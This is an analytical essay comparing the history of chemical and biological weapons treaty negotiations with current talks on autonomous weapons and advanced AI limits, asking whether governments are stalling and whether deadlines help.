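A nerve agent factory can look much like a pesticide factory, and a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. Limits on AI face the same difficulty, because one data centre can do both permitted and forbidden work. Governments took 24 years to agree on a chemical weapons ban that inspectors could check. They banned biological weapons in about three years by leaving out inspections, and have not managed to add them since.

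### Chemical weapons talks before 1984

The Geneva disarmament conference took up chemical weapons in 1968. Britain soon proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, and a treaty banning those opened for signature in 1972. Its members promised to go on negotiating about chemical weapons "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement", but agreement took another 20 years. Kenyon writes in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that the main obstacle in the 1970s was inspection. The Soviet bloc rejected all visits to its sites, and the West insisted on them.

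Between 1972 and 1978, delegations submitted about 60 working papers but did not set up a formal negotiating group. The United States and the Soviet Union announced in July 1974 that they would work towards a joint proposal. They began talks two years later and ended them in July 1980 without a proposal, although they had agreed on several ideas that ended up in the final treaty, such as declarations of stocks and a ten-year period for destroying them. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that before 1980 governments did not pursue the subject with "the necessary determination". The record of those years doesn't support the stronger charge of stalling.

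### A mandate that ruled out finishing

In April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a complete draft treaty. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but it became the basis of the rolling text, in which negotiators wrote agreed passages as plain text, put rival proposals in square brackets and recorded reservations in footnotes. The list of articles hardly changed after 1984, while the technical annexes kept growing.

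The committee's mandate allowed it to work out the whole treaty "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete those words, which they saw as a sign of weak commitment. The United States in particular opposed the change, and Bernauer notes that it had given no public reason by the end of 1989. Under the conference's consensus rule, one objection was enough to block the change. The governments had given their negotiators a job they could not complete, like the student companies that sent envoys without authority to sign.

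The restriction looks like a stalling tactic, but other American conduct in the same years suggests otherwise. The United States invited delegations to a chemical weapons destruction site in Utah in 1983, and the Soviet Union and most of its allies declined. In 1986 the United States became the first member of the conference to give details of its stocks and where it stored them. It may have wanted a treaty while keeping control over when the other countries could finish it.

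### New weapons during the talks

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969. In December 1987 it started again, with "binary" shells that keep two less poisonous ingredients apart until the shell is in flight. The Reagan administration argued that the old stock was decaying and that Moscow would not negotiate seriously unless Washington had a programme to give up.

The dates fit that argument only loosely. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons, and in August his government accepted the inspections it had refused for years. American production began four months after that concession. Supporters could reply that Congress had approved the money in 1985, so Soviet leaders knew production was coming. The United States did trade the programme away, agreeing in June 1990 to stop production and stopping that year. By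 contrast, it had kept its multiple-warhead missiles out of the SALT agreement.

The Soviet programme was secret, so nobody could bargain over it. In 1991 and 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the main Soviet chemical weapons institute, reported that it had developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and had continued the work after Gorbachev's announcement. By his account, one aim was to have agents that would not appear on the treaty's lists. The authorities arrested him in October 1992, weeks after negotiators finished the treaty, and dropped the case in 1994. Moscow has denied having such a programme, but its decision to prosecute him for revealing state secrets suggests that he had not made them up.

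The treaty's members added Novichok agents to its lists only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

The Soviet case shows that a government can make a sincere concession on inspections while one of its own institutes works around the treaty. Gorbachev may not have known everything the institute was doing. Neither programme shows that the government behind it was using the whole negotiation as cover, since both governments ended up signing.

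### What ended the delay

On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. In a challenge inspection, one member can demand a visit to a suspicious site in another at short notice. That October delegates toured the Soviet chemical weapons base at Shikhany.

The talks still took five more years, partly because Western governments now faced the inspections they had demanded. The American draft of 1984 had limited challenge inspections to sites that a government owned or controlled, which would have exposed far more of the Soviet economy than of the American one. Cooper (1990), an adviser to the British delegation, explained in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first thought of these visits as "rather dramatic measures of last resort", and that their scope had become particularly hard to settle. In July 1991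 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a version that gave the inspected country more control.

Moscow in effect tested Washington's sincerity by accepting the demand that seemed to be blocking the treaty. The result was mixed, because Washington weakened its own demand but did not drop it or walk out. Under the final treaty, inspectors may ask to go anywhere, but the inspected country may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and may keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

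The two main owners of chemical weapons also had to convince each other and everyone else that they would disarm. By their own figures, the Soviet Union held 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States 29,000. In September 1989 they agreed to visit each other's sites and exchange data on their stocks, starting with general figures and moving on to detailed ones that inspectors could check. In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev agreed to cut to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002, and to 500 tonnes within eight years of a worldwide treaty taking effect. A conference would then decide whether they should destroy the rest.

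That agreement never entered into force, and its last step was itself an obstacle because it would have let the two countries keep weapons that everyone else had to give up. France also wanted to allow a reserve. In May 1991, after a war in which American troops had faced an Iraqi army that had chemical weapons, Bush accepted total destruction.

On 19 March 1992 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft treaty. It used all the language that negotiators had already agreed and proposed a compromise on each point still open. The draft differed from the American position on several important issues, but the United States supported the effort. The committee's German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, followed with his own full text in June. The United States accepted von Wagner's text on 23 July, and on 3 September the conference sent the treaty to the United Nations,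 less than six months after Evans presented his draft.

Delegations can defend their own wording in a bracketed draft clause by clause without rejecting the treaty, but a complete text makes them decide whether they prefer the whole package to nothing. But this method worked in 1992 partly because the Cold War was over, Iraq had shown what chemical weapons could do, and Bush wanted to sign. A similar attempt failed in the 2001 biological weapons talks.

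### Destruction took longer than negotiation

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It needed ratification by any 65 countries, so no particular state could hold it up, as nine now hold up the nuclear test ban. It took effect on 29 April 1997. States with chemical weapons had ten years to destroy their stocks, and members could extend the deadline to 15 years.

| Step | Treaty deadline | Russia | United States |
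|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 1% of the stock | April 2000 | April 2003 | Met |
| Destroy everything | April 2007, or April 2012 with an extension | 27 September 2017 | 7 July 2023 |

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 26 years after the treaty entered into force, 11 years past the latest date the treaty allowed. Destruction took two years longer than the negotiations had.

The delays had mostly ordinary causes. Destroying old munitions safely is difficult, and stricter environmental standards had made it much more expensive, as Kenyon points out. Residents near some American depots opposed incinerators, and Russia relied on foreign money to build its plants. The delays also gained the owners little. Inspectors had sealed the declared weapons, checked them regularly and kept a permanent presence at the destruction plants, so an owner that fell behind faced costs and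 embarrassment without enlarging its arsenal. Members could be patient for the same reason that the six powers could extend their interim deal with Iran.

A different American delay did deprive inspectors of information. The United States declared its weapons on time, but Congress was slow to pass the law needed to collect data from private chemical companies. Two years after the treaty took effect, its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had received no data on American industry and could not inspect it. Companies in other countries were becoming less willing to accept inspections that their American competitors did not face.

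### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 treaty on biological weapons is less than four printed pages long and has no inspectors. Several governments regretted this as soon as the negotiations closed, according to The Trench's *Introduction to Historical Notes, Issue #3*. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside civilian research institutes. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

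In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. They had a rolling text by 1997, and in March 2001 their Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a complete compromise text of about 210 pages, much as von Wagner had done. Tóth's text would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, created an organisation to visit some of them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations.

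On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol, and that no redrafting along the same lines would help. He argued that the protocol would not make violations easier to detect, because a violator could hide a small biological programme in a legitimate laboratory. He also said that visits could reveal American drug companies' trade secrets and expose the country's work on defences against biological attack.

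Critics answered that the protocol did not have to catch every cheat, because declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to run and give governments grounds to ask questions. They added that negotiators had already weakened the inspections to meet American concerns, and that chemical companies were already subject to stricter ones. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, which led some critics to suspect that Washington did not want to declare them. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group has not met since.

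The technical objection was serious, because a vessel used to grow bacteria for a weapon can be small and quickly cleaned, while a stock of nerve agent fills a depot. But this was at least as much a reason to improve the protocol as to abandon it, and Washington proposed no other binding verification system. I would not call this stalling, because Washington refused openly. The refusal may have suited some other governments that had their own objections to the draft and no longer had to voice them.

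Members did not formally return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events, a reporting service run by the researcher Richard Guthrie. Members encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), written in August, delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report and had five working days left, in December. An Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

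Finishing the report would not start any inspections. After a quarter of a century, the nearly complete text is a plan for further discussions, and delegates were still deciding what those discussions might cover on verification.

### Syria, 2013–14

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Within weeks the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW ordered Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and to eliminate all its chemical weapons material and equipment by mid-2014.

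Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and missed several interim dates for moving them to port. The last chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, nine months after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other countries destroyed them, mostly at sea or in their own plants. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. The whole process was much faster than in Russia or the United States, although Syria's stock was only about 3% of the size of the Soviet one and Syria did not have to destroy the most dangerous chemicals itself.

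The declaration was false. From 2014 inspectors reported gaps in it, and they had resolved only seven of 26 issues by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, but Syria did none of what the organisation asked. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

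Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government opened the sites. In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and said that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been part of the programme. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs in August. The record may never be complete. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that investigators are trying to find out how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts a fully accurate declaration is possible.

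The threat of force therefore got Syria to quickly give up all the chemical weapons it admitted to owning. It did much less about the rest, because inspectors could tell that Syria's figures were inconsistent but not where the missing weapons were. By then the threat had also faded, and Russia was protecting Syria in the Security Council.

### Separating civilian from military AI

The chemical treaty handles dual use by defining weapons according to their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. This definition covers agents invented since 1992. For routine checks, the treaty also lists specific chemicals and sets thresholds for them. A country may make only one tonne a year of the most dangerous group at its main permitted site, whereas a plant making chemicals with large civilian uses has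 to report only if it makes more than 30 tonnes.

Like the chemical treaty's lists, a cap on training computation would go out of date, and developers could design around it, as Soviet chemists reportedly did with the lists. The chemical treaty has a simplified procedure for changing its lists. A similar procedure would let an AI treaty's members lower the cap when algorithms improve, without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

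The purpose test applies less well to AI. An amount of nerve agent can be too large for any legitimate use, but the same abilities that make a general-purpose AI system useful for programming may also make it dangerous, even if its developer means no harm. Negotiators would probably need a capability threshold instead.

Commercial secrecy looks easier to manage. Most chemical plants declare their output only in wide ranges, and inspectors visit under agreements that set out how much they may see. If an AI treaty used ranges, one would have to end exactly at the cap on training compute. Otherwise a company could report that a training run used between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and nobody could tell whether it had broken a cap of 10^24. Short-notice inspections would also have to happen faster than they do for chemical weapons, because a developer with several days' warning could move a copy of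 a finished model almost anywhere.

The chemical industry also had little to lose from a ban. Its leaders decided early that they needed to be seen supporting it, and few of their companies wanted to make weapons. Limits on advanced AI, by contrast, would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

Military value may be an even larger difference. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call it the most important influence on whether governments want to limit a weapon. The superpowers could give up chemical weapons partly because they relied on nuclear ones to deter each other. Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may work.

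Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, fear that military AI will follow the same path as the biological treaty. They examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. The paper came out of a two-day research event and counts treaties without weighing their importance, but the pattern fits the two cases here. Governments that want a quick AI agreement could copy the biological treaty and promise to add inspectors later. That treaty still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union used their absence to build weapons.

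## Have talks about AI been stalled so far?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rules. Russia has deliberately prolonged those talks, and fairly openly. The United States and China are not known to be negotiating any limit on AI development, so they have had no known talks to stall. European-led talks on AI and human rights finished in about two years, after governments agreed that the treaty need not apply fully to private companies.

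### A mandate that left the main question open

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, so its 128 members could regulate autonomous weapons by adding another. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Lethal autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Members held informal expert meetings on them in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2018, campaigners were complaining about the pace. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a campaigning non-profit, the members' annual meeting that November ended five minutes before midnight with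 an agreement to keep talking, but with "no clear objective" and less time for decisions.

Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that Russia and other opponents stopped the experts from submitting a report on their work at the December 2021 review conference. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022. The experts' mandate has changed slowly.

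| Decision | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" | Informal meetings, 2014–16 |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 10 days in 2022 |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 30 days over three years |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Two years |

The 2023 mandate, which United Nations (2025) reproduces, added that the experts should work on the instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing from the country that chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula". The wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft, but it also meant that three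 years of work could not settle whether there would be a treaty.

The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text in 2024. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This rule is common in negotiations because it lets parties trade one clause for another. But it also let any delegation reopen any passage on the last day.

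Russia raised procedural objections at the members' annual meetings. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other members restricted observers' participation, so the meeting had to go ahead informally. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, wrote that Russian delegates had tried similar moves before. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The delegates skipped the general debate and approved the dates for 2026.

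Support for a treaty still grew. More than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against. The count covers more states than the convention has members, so it includes some that have no say in Geneva.

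### Fifteen hours in September 2026

The experts' last session under the 2023 mandate ended on 4 September 2026. In the final stage, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). They removed requirements that autonomous weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", and a passage on ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which covers the same investigation, reports that they also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The meeting was closed to cameras and campaigners. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

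The group then adopted the report by consensus. A week later the members discussed it at a preparatory meeting, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* gives an automatic transcript. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. Both had a point, since the members had agreed for the first time on a description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had long eluded them, but the elements they adopted are not binding.

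The United States and Russia joined the consensus after getting their changes, which looks more like hard bargaining than stalling. But they gave up very little by joining, because they were agreeing to a list of elements for some future instrument.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The members met again for their review conference on 16 November. By then a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of its objections to the rules of procedure.

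*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the central sentence changed over the following days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | The task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
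| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

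The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thoeni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the deal "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

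The change of verb probably matters less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention and could vote if it had to. The Geneva experts don't know what kind of document they are writing, and any of the 128 members can block it.

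### The reasons that governments gave

Russia has been open about its lack of interest in new rules. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who noted in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate argued that existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, fully covers autonomous weapons. He saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, thought the weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to decide how its forces keep control of them. He wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

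The American delegate asked for more time, saying the experts still had to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when a government should repeat its legal review of a weapon after modifying it. The second question is hard for weapons whose software changes after approval. The delegate said the next stage would "almost certainly" need several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical issues. Extra sessions would speed up the work, so this was not simply a request for delay.

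India also wanted to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. China supported developing rules within the convention, under a mandate that everyone could accept.

Unresolved technical questions don't explain why the talks could not move on to negotiations. France listed much the same questions as the United States, including legal reviews of modified weapons, and was still willing to start negotiating an instrument. Negotiators can work on such questions while they draft, as they did for most of the chemical weapons talks. The disagreement was over whether to have binding rules at all. Probably no treaty was acceptable to both sides, because the main military powers preferred no treaty to any that the majority would have wanted.

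American policy was also changing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to InternetUA. Delegates who don't know their own government's future rules have a reason other than stalling to avoid commitments, though this can't explain the years before 2026.

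### What armies used in the meantime

Fortune (2021) mentioned reports that Azerbaijan had used autonomous munitions in its war with Armenia and that Israel had deployed autonomous guns in its latest conflict with Hamas at the time. A campaigner told the magazine that technology was beginning to outpace diplomacy. Since then, both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and sometimes attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. By November 2026, AI-assisted weapons had also appeared in Sudan and the Middle East.

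American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to InternetUA's summary of the Washington Post report. A system that proposes targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon as the experts define it. But the deleted requirement that humans review AI-selected targets would have covered this practice, so the dispute in September was about current practice as well as future weapons.

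Armies adopted the technology during the talks, but this record does not show that the talks helped them do so. No standstill was in force, and Ukraine and Russia would have built drones regardless of the talks in Geneva. Delay may still make an agreement harder to reach, as it did with multiple-warhead missiles.

### Was Russia stalling?

Russia's conduct shows several signs that negotiation researchers associate with stalling. It raised procedural obstacles in 2024 and 2026, and on the last day of the review conference it repeatedly took the floor to object and propose minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Its chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The companies that stalled in the student experiment also sent envoys who could not sign.

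The majority also in effect tried one of the harder tests, granting the demand that seemed to be blocking agreement. It gave up the protocol, and then the presumption that the result would be binding. Russia then objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". These objections were hardly new, since Russia had already asked for a forum limited to discussion. Anyone who took that request literally could have predicted that a softer mandate to negotiate would fail too.

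Russia has a veto in Geneva but would have none over a treaty that willing states negotiated among themselves. It therefore gains from keeping the Geneva talks going if they discourage other states from writing such a treaty, which fits its objection to moving the subject elsewhere. Delay spares Russia the stigma and political pressure that the treaty would bring, though the treaty would not legally bind it. I infer this motive from Russia's interests and public statements, and no leaked instructions confirm it. I still think it is fair to call this stalling, because Russia insists on a process whose declared aim it rejects, even though it has openly opposed new rules.

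The case that the United States has stalled is weaker. It offered an end point, though a distant and non-binding one, and it openly opposes a treaty. Its delegates may have been bargaining in earnest for a voluntary agreement. But a five-year path would have run until 2031, and the United States has more to lose from early limits than most other members. CIGI also reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI before February 2026, though other governments can respond to an open refusal more easily than to delay.

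### Why the majority stayed

Governments that wanted a treaty accepted the new mandate knowing its weaknesses. Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Switzerland said that extending the existing mandate would not match the urgency of the subject. Panama proposed cutting the experts' meetings to at most five days if the new mandate resembled the old one, so that repeating it would at least have had a consequence.

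Yet they accepted the softer text rather than let the conference fail. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters on the last day. This sounds like agreement bias, since failing to agree might have pushed willing governments into a separate process sooner. In 2021, Fortune reported hopes that the failure of that year's conference would have this effect. The General Assembly has since passed several resolutions on autonomous weapons, but in 2026 drafting was still taking place under the same convention.

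There were also practical reasons to keep the talks inside the convention. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere might deepen divisions between states. South Korea said that rules would work only if all the major military powers were involved. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the countries most likely to use these weapons. The majority therefore had to choose between a weak process with those countries and a stronger one without them.

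Løvold argued during the conference that the draft seemed designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process for years to come". The two-year limit is a modest reason to doubt this. If the experts produce no complete draft by 2028, or produce one that avoids the question of legal force, governments that want binding rules will have much less reason to accept a third multi-year mandate.

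### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles the notification system that Lim and Kok described. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI. That month they also reached an understanding on keeping humans in charge of military AI.

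None of these measures limits what either country may build. A government can report incidents and keep officers in charge of its weapons while training ever larger models. No cap on training runs or data centres is known to be under negotiation, and there is no draft text to delay. It would therefore be wrong to say the two governments are stalling a treaty on advanced AI. They are still discussing whether and how to negotiate, and limits on development may not be on the agenda.

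A government can gain as much time by not starting negotiations as by stalling them. Either government could use the dialogue to tell critics at home that it is already dealing with the issue. But there are ordinary reasons for the lack of negotiations. China sees American chip controls as an attempt to hold it back, so it will be wary of any limit that preserves the American lead. The United States has that lead and its companies' secrets to protect.

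The incident channel is an early test of whether governments are stalling because it needs no further agreement on AI limits. The governments could name the officials responsible, define which events they must report, and run an exercise within weeks. If they are still discussing how to define an incident after a year, that would be a much stronger sign of stalling than the absence of a treaty today. The dialogue is a weaker test because regular meetings are easy to hold and officials can spend them restating positions. A better measure is whether technical experts attend and are allowed to discuss how inspectors would verify a limit on training.

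### The Council of Europe's quicker treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI started work in 2022, and the Council adopted a treaty in May 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that September, on the day it opened for signature. The treaty needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

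The hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States, which took part without being a member, wanted each government to decide how far the treaty would apply to business. Campaign groups objected that this would exempt the companies that build most AI systems. The final text requires governments to apply the treaty to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but they may use "other appropriate measures" instead of the treaty's obligations, and they must declare which they have chosen.

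The treaty has other large exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a very powerful model without the treaty applying until shortly before release.

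The United States had no veto in the Council of Europe talks, since the members could have adopted a treaty without it. They accepted a narrower text to get its signature. In the Geneva talks, the majority also made concessions to the United States and Russia, but received only a mandate for further work.

The advantage of a narrow treaty over an endless draft is that everyone can read its exemptions and argue for removing them. But governments may cite the treaty as proof that they have dealt with the problem and never add what they left out, as happened with inspections in the biological weapons treaty. A cap on training runs with the Strasbourg exemptions could be ready to sign within two years, but governments would not have to apply it to the private companies that train most advanced AI.

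## Do deadlines and voting rules stop stalling?

A deadline stops stalling only if the stalling state loses something when the date passes. Voting removes a single state's power to block a text, but it cannot make that state sign, and in AI talks the states with the most reason to block a limit are also the ones whose signatures matter most.

### Agreements at the last minute

In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the best-known experiments on deadlines. Pairs of anonymous players bargained by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets set their chance of winning a prize. If they hadn't agreed when time ran out, neither got anything. Many agreements came in the last few seconds. Varying the prizes and what the players knew about them changed the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

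In 2014 and 2015, 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey played department heads dividing a salary budget in pairs. The one who scored better on a quiz could point to an earlier two-to-one split, and the other could ask for equal shares. Without a deal, both got nothing. With ten minutes to bargain, 4 of 89 pairs (4%) failed to agree. With 90 seconds, 22 of 70 (31%) failed, and with 45 seconds, 38% did. The pairs with 90 seconds still had time to bargain, exchanging about five offers on average. Those that agreed settled on almost the same split as the pairs with ten minutes, giving the better scorer 60% instead of 59%.

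In the ten-minute group, 41% of agreements came in the last tenth of the time, compared with 73% in the 90-second group. Sincere parties also save their concessions for the end, so a lack of movement a month before a deadline is weak evidence that the other side is stalling.

Both players in these experiments lost everything when time ran out. A staller may instead gain when time runs out, as the stalling companies in the earlier student experiment did, so it may be waiting for the deadline.

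Time pressure generally makes negotiators concede more, but *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a review of earlier experiments, found weaker effects when the opponent was tough and inflexible. Time pressure also affected strategy less in complex negotiations than in simple ones. An AI treaty is complex and a staller is inflexible, so a deadline might draw concessions mainly from the side that is negotiating sincerely.

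Hurried agreements may also not last. Pinfari (2010), in *Time to agree*, compared 68 negotiation episodes in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Agreements were consistently more durable when negotiators faced little or no time pressure, especially in complex talks. In the cases Pinfari studied closely, including the Dayton and Camp David talks, pressure helped only when mediators applied it to a narrow, well-defined deadlock. Mediators may set deadlines mostly in the hardest conflicts, which would explain some of the difference. Still, a deadline for one disputed clause looks safer than one for a whole treaty.

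### Whether to extend a deadline

In *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) work out when extra time helps. In their model, two players each favour their own proposal, which can be good or poor for both of them, because they get a private benefit if it wins. Each player knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. In AI talks, two governments might each offer a method of inspecting data centres, and each might prefer its own method, even if it works badly, because that method reveals fewer of its own secrets.

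Suppose a good proposal is worth G more to each player than a poor one, and the private benefit is B. If the two had to decide at once, the owner of a poor proposal would insist on it whenever it thought the chance that the other proposal was also poor was above

(G − B) / G

If G is 100 and B is 40, that level is 60%. Both players lose from delay, and if they reach the deadline without agreeing, a coin toss decides the outcome.

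The owner of a good proposal never gives way. The owner of a poor one may concede early, and becomes more convinced that the other side's proposal is good the longer that side holds out. Shortly before the deadline, concessions stop. If the owners of poor proposals by then think it likely enough that the other side's proposal is good, they give way at the last instant. Otherwise they hold out, and the coin toss decides. Extending the deadline hurts if they would have given way at the end anyway, because it only delays agreement. It helps if they would have held out, because it leaves more time for early concessions. The best deadline is the shortest one that gets every poor proposal withdrawn by the end, although the players should decide at once if the initial conflict is very small or very large.

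Damiano and colleagues use "stalling" to mean holding out and then conceding at the last instant, but nobody in their model benefits from delay the way a staller in arms talks does. Their model also always ends with a decision at the deadline, whereas negotiators often miss a diplomatic deadline and keep talking.

### Dates that pass without consequence

When a deadline arrives, each government has to choose between another month of talks and leaving. If another month seemed worthwhile the day before, it usually still does, so the parties extend the deadline. Because they expect this, they have little reason to make their final concessions by the original date.

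World trade talks repeatedly missed their deadlines. Crawford Falconer, a New Zealand ambassador who chaired the agriculture negotiations, refused to announce a new date after members had missed one. "Deadlines have no credibility", he said, according to the NZ Herald. In July 2014 members missed the date for adopting an agreement on customs procedures, and some of them said the failure would kill the whole deal. Raghavan replied in *Misplaced claims of deadline sanctity for TFA* that it was only the latest in a long line of missed deadlines. Members adopted the agreement that November.

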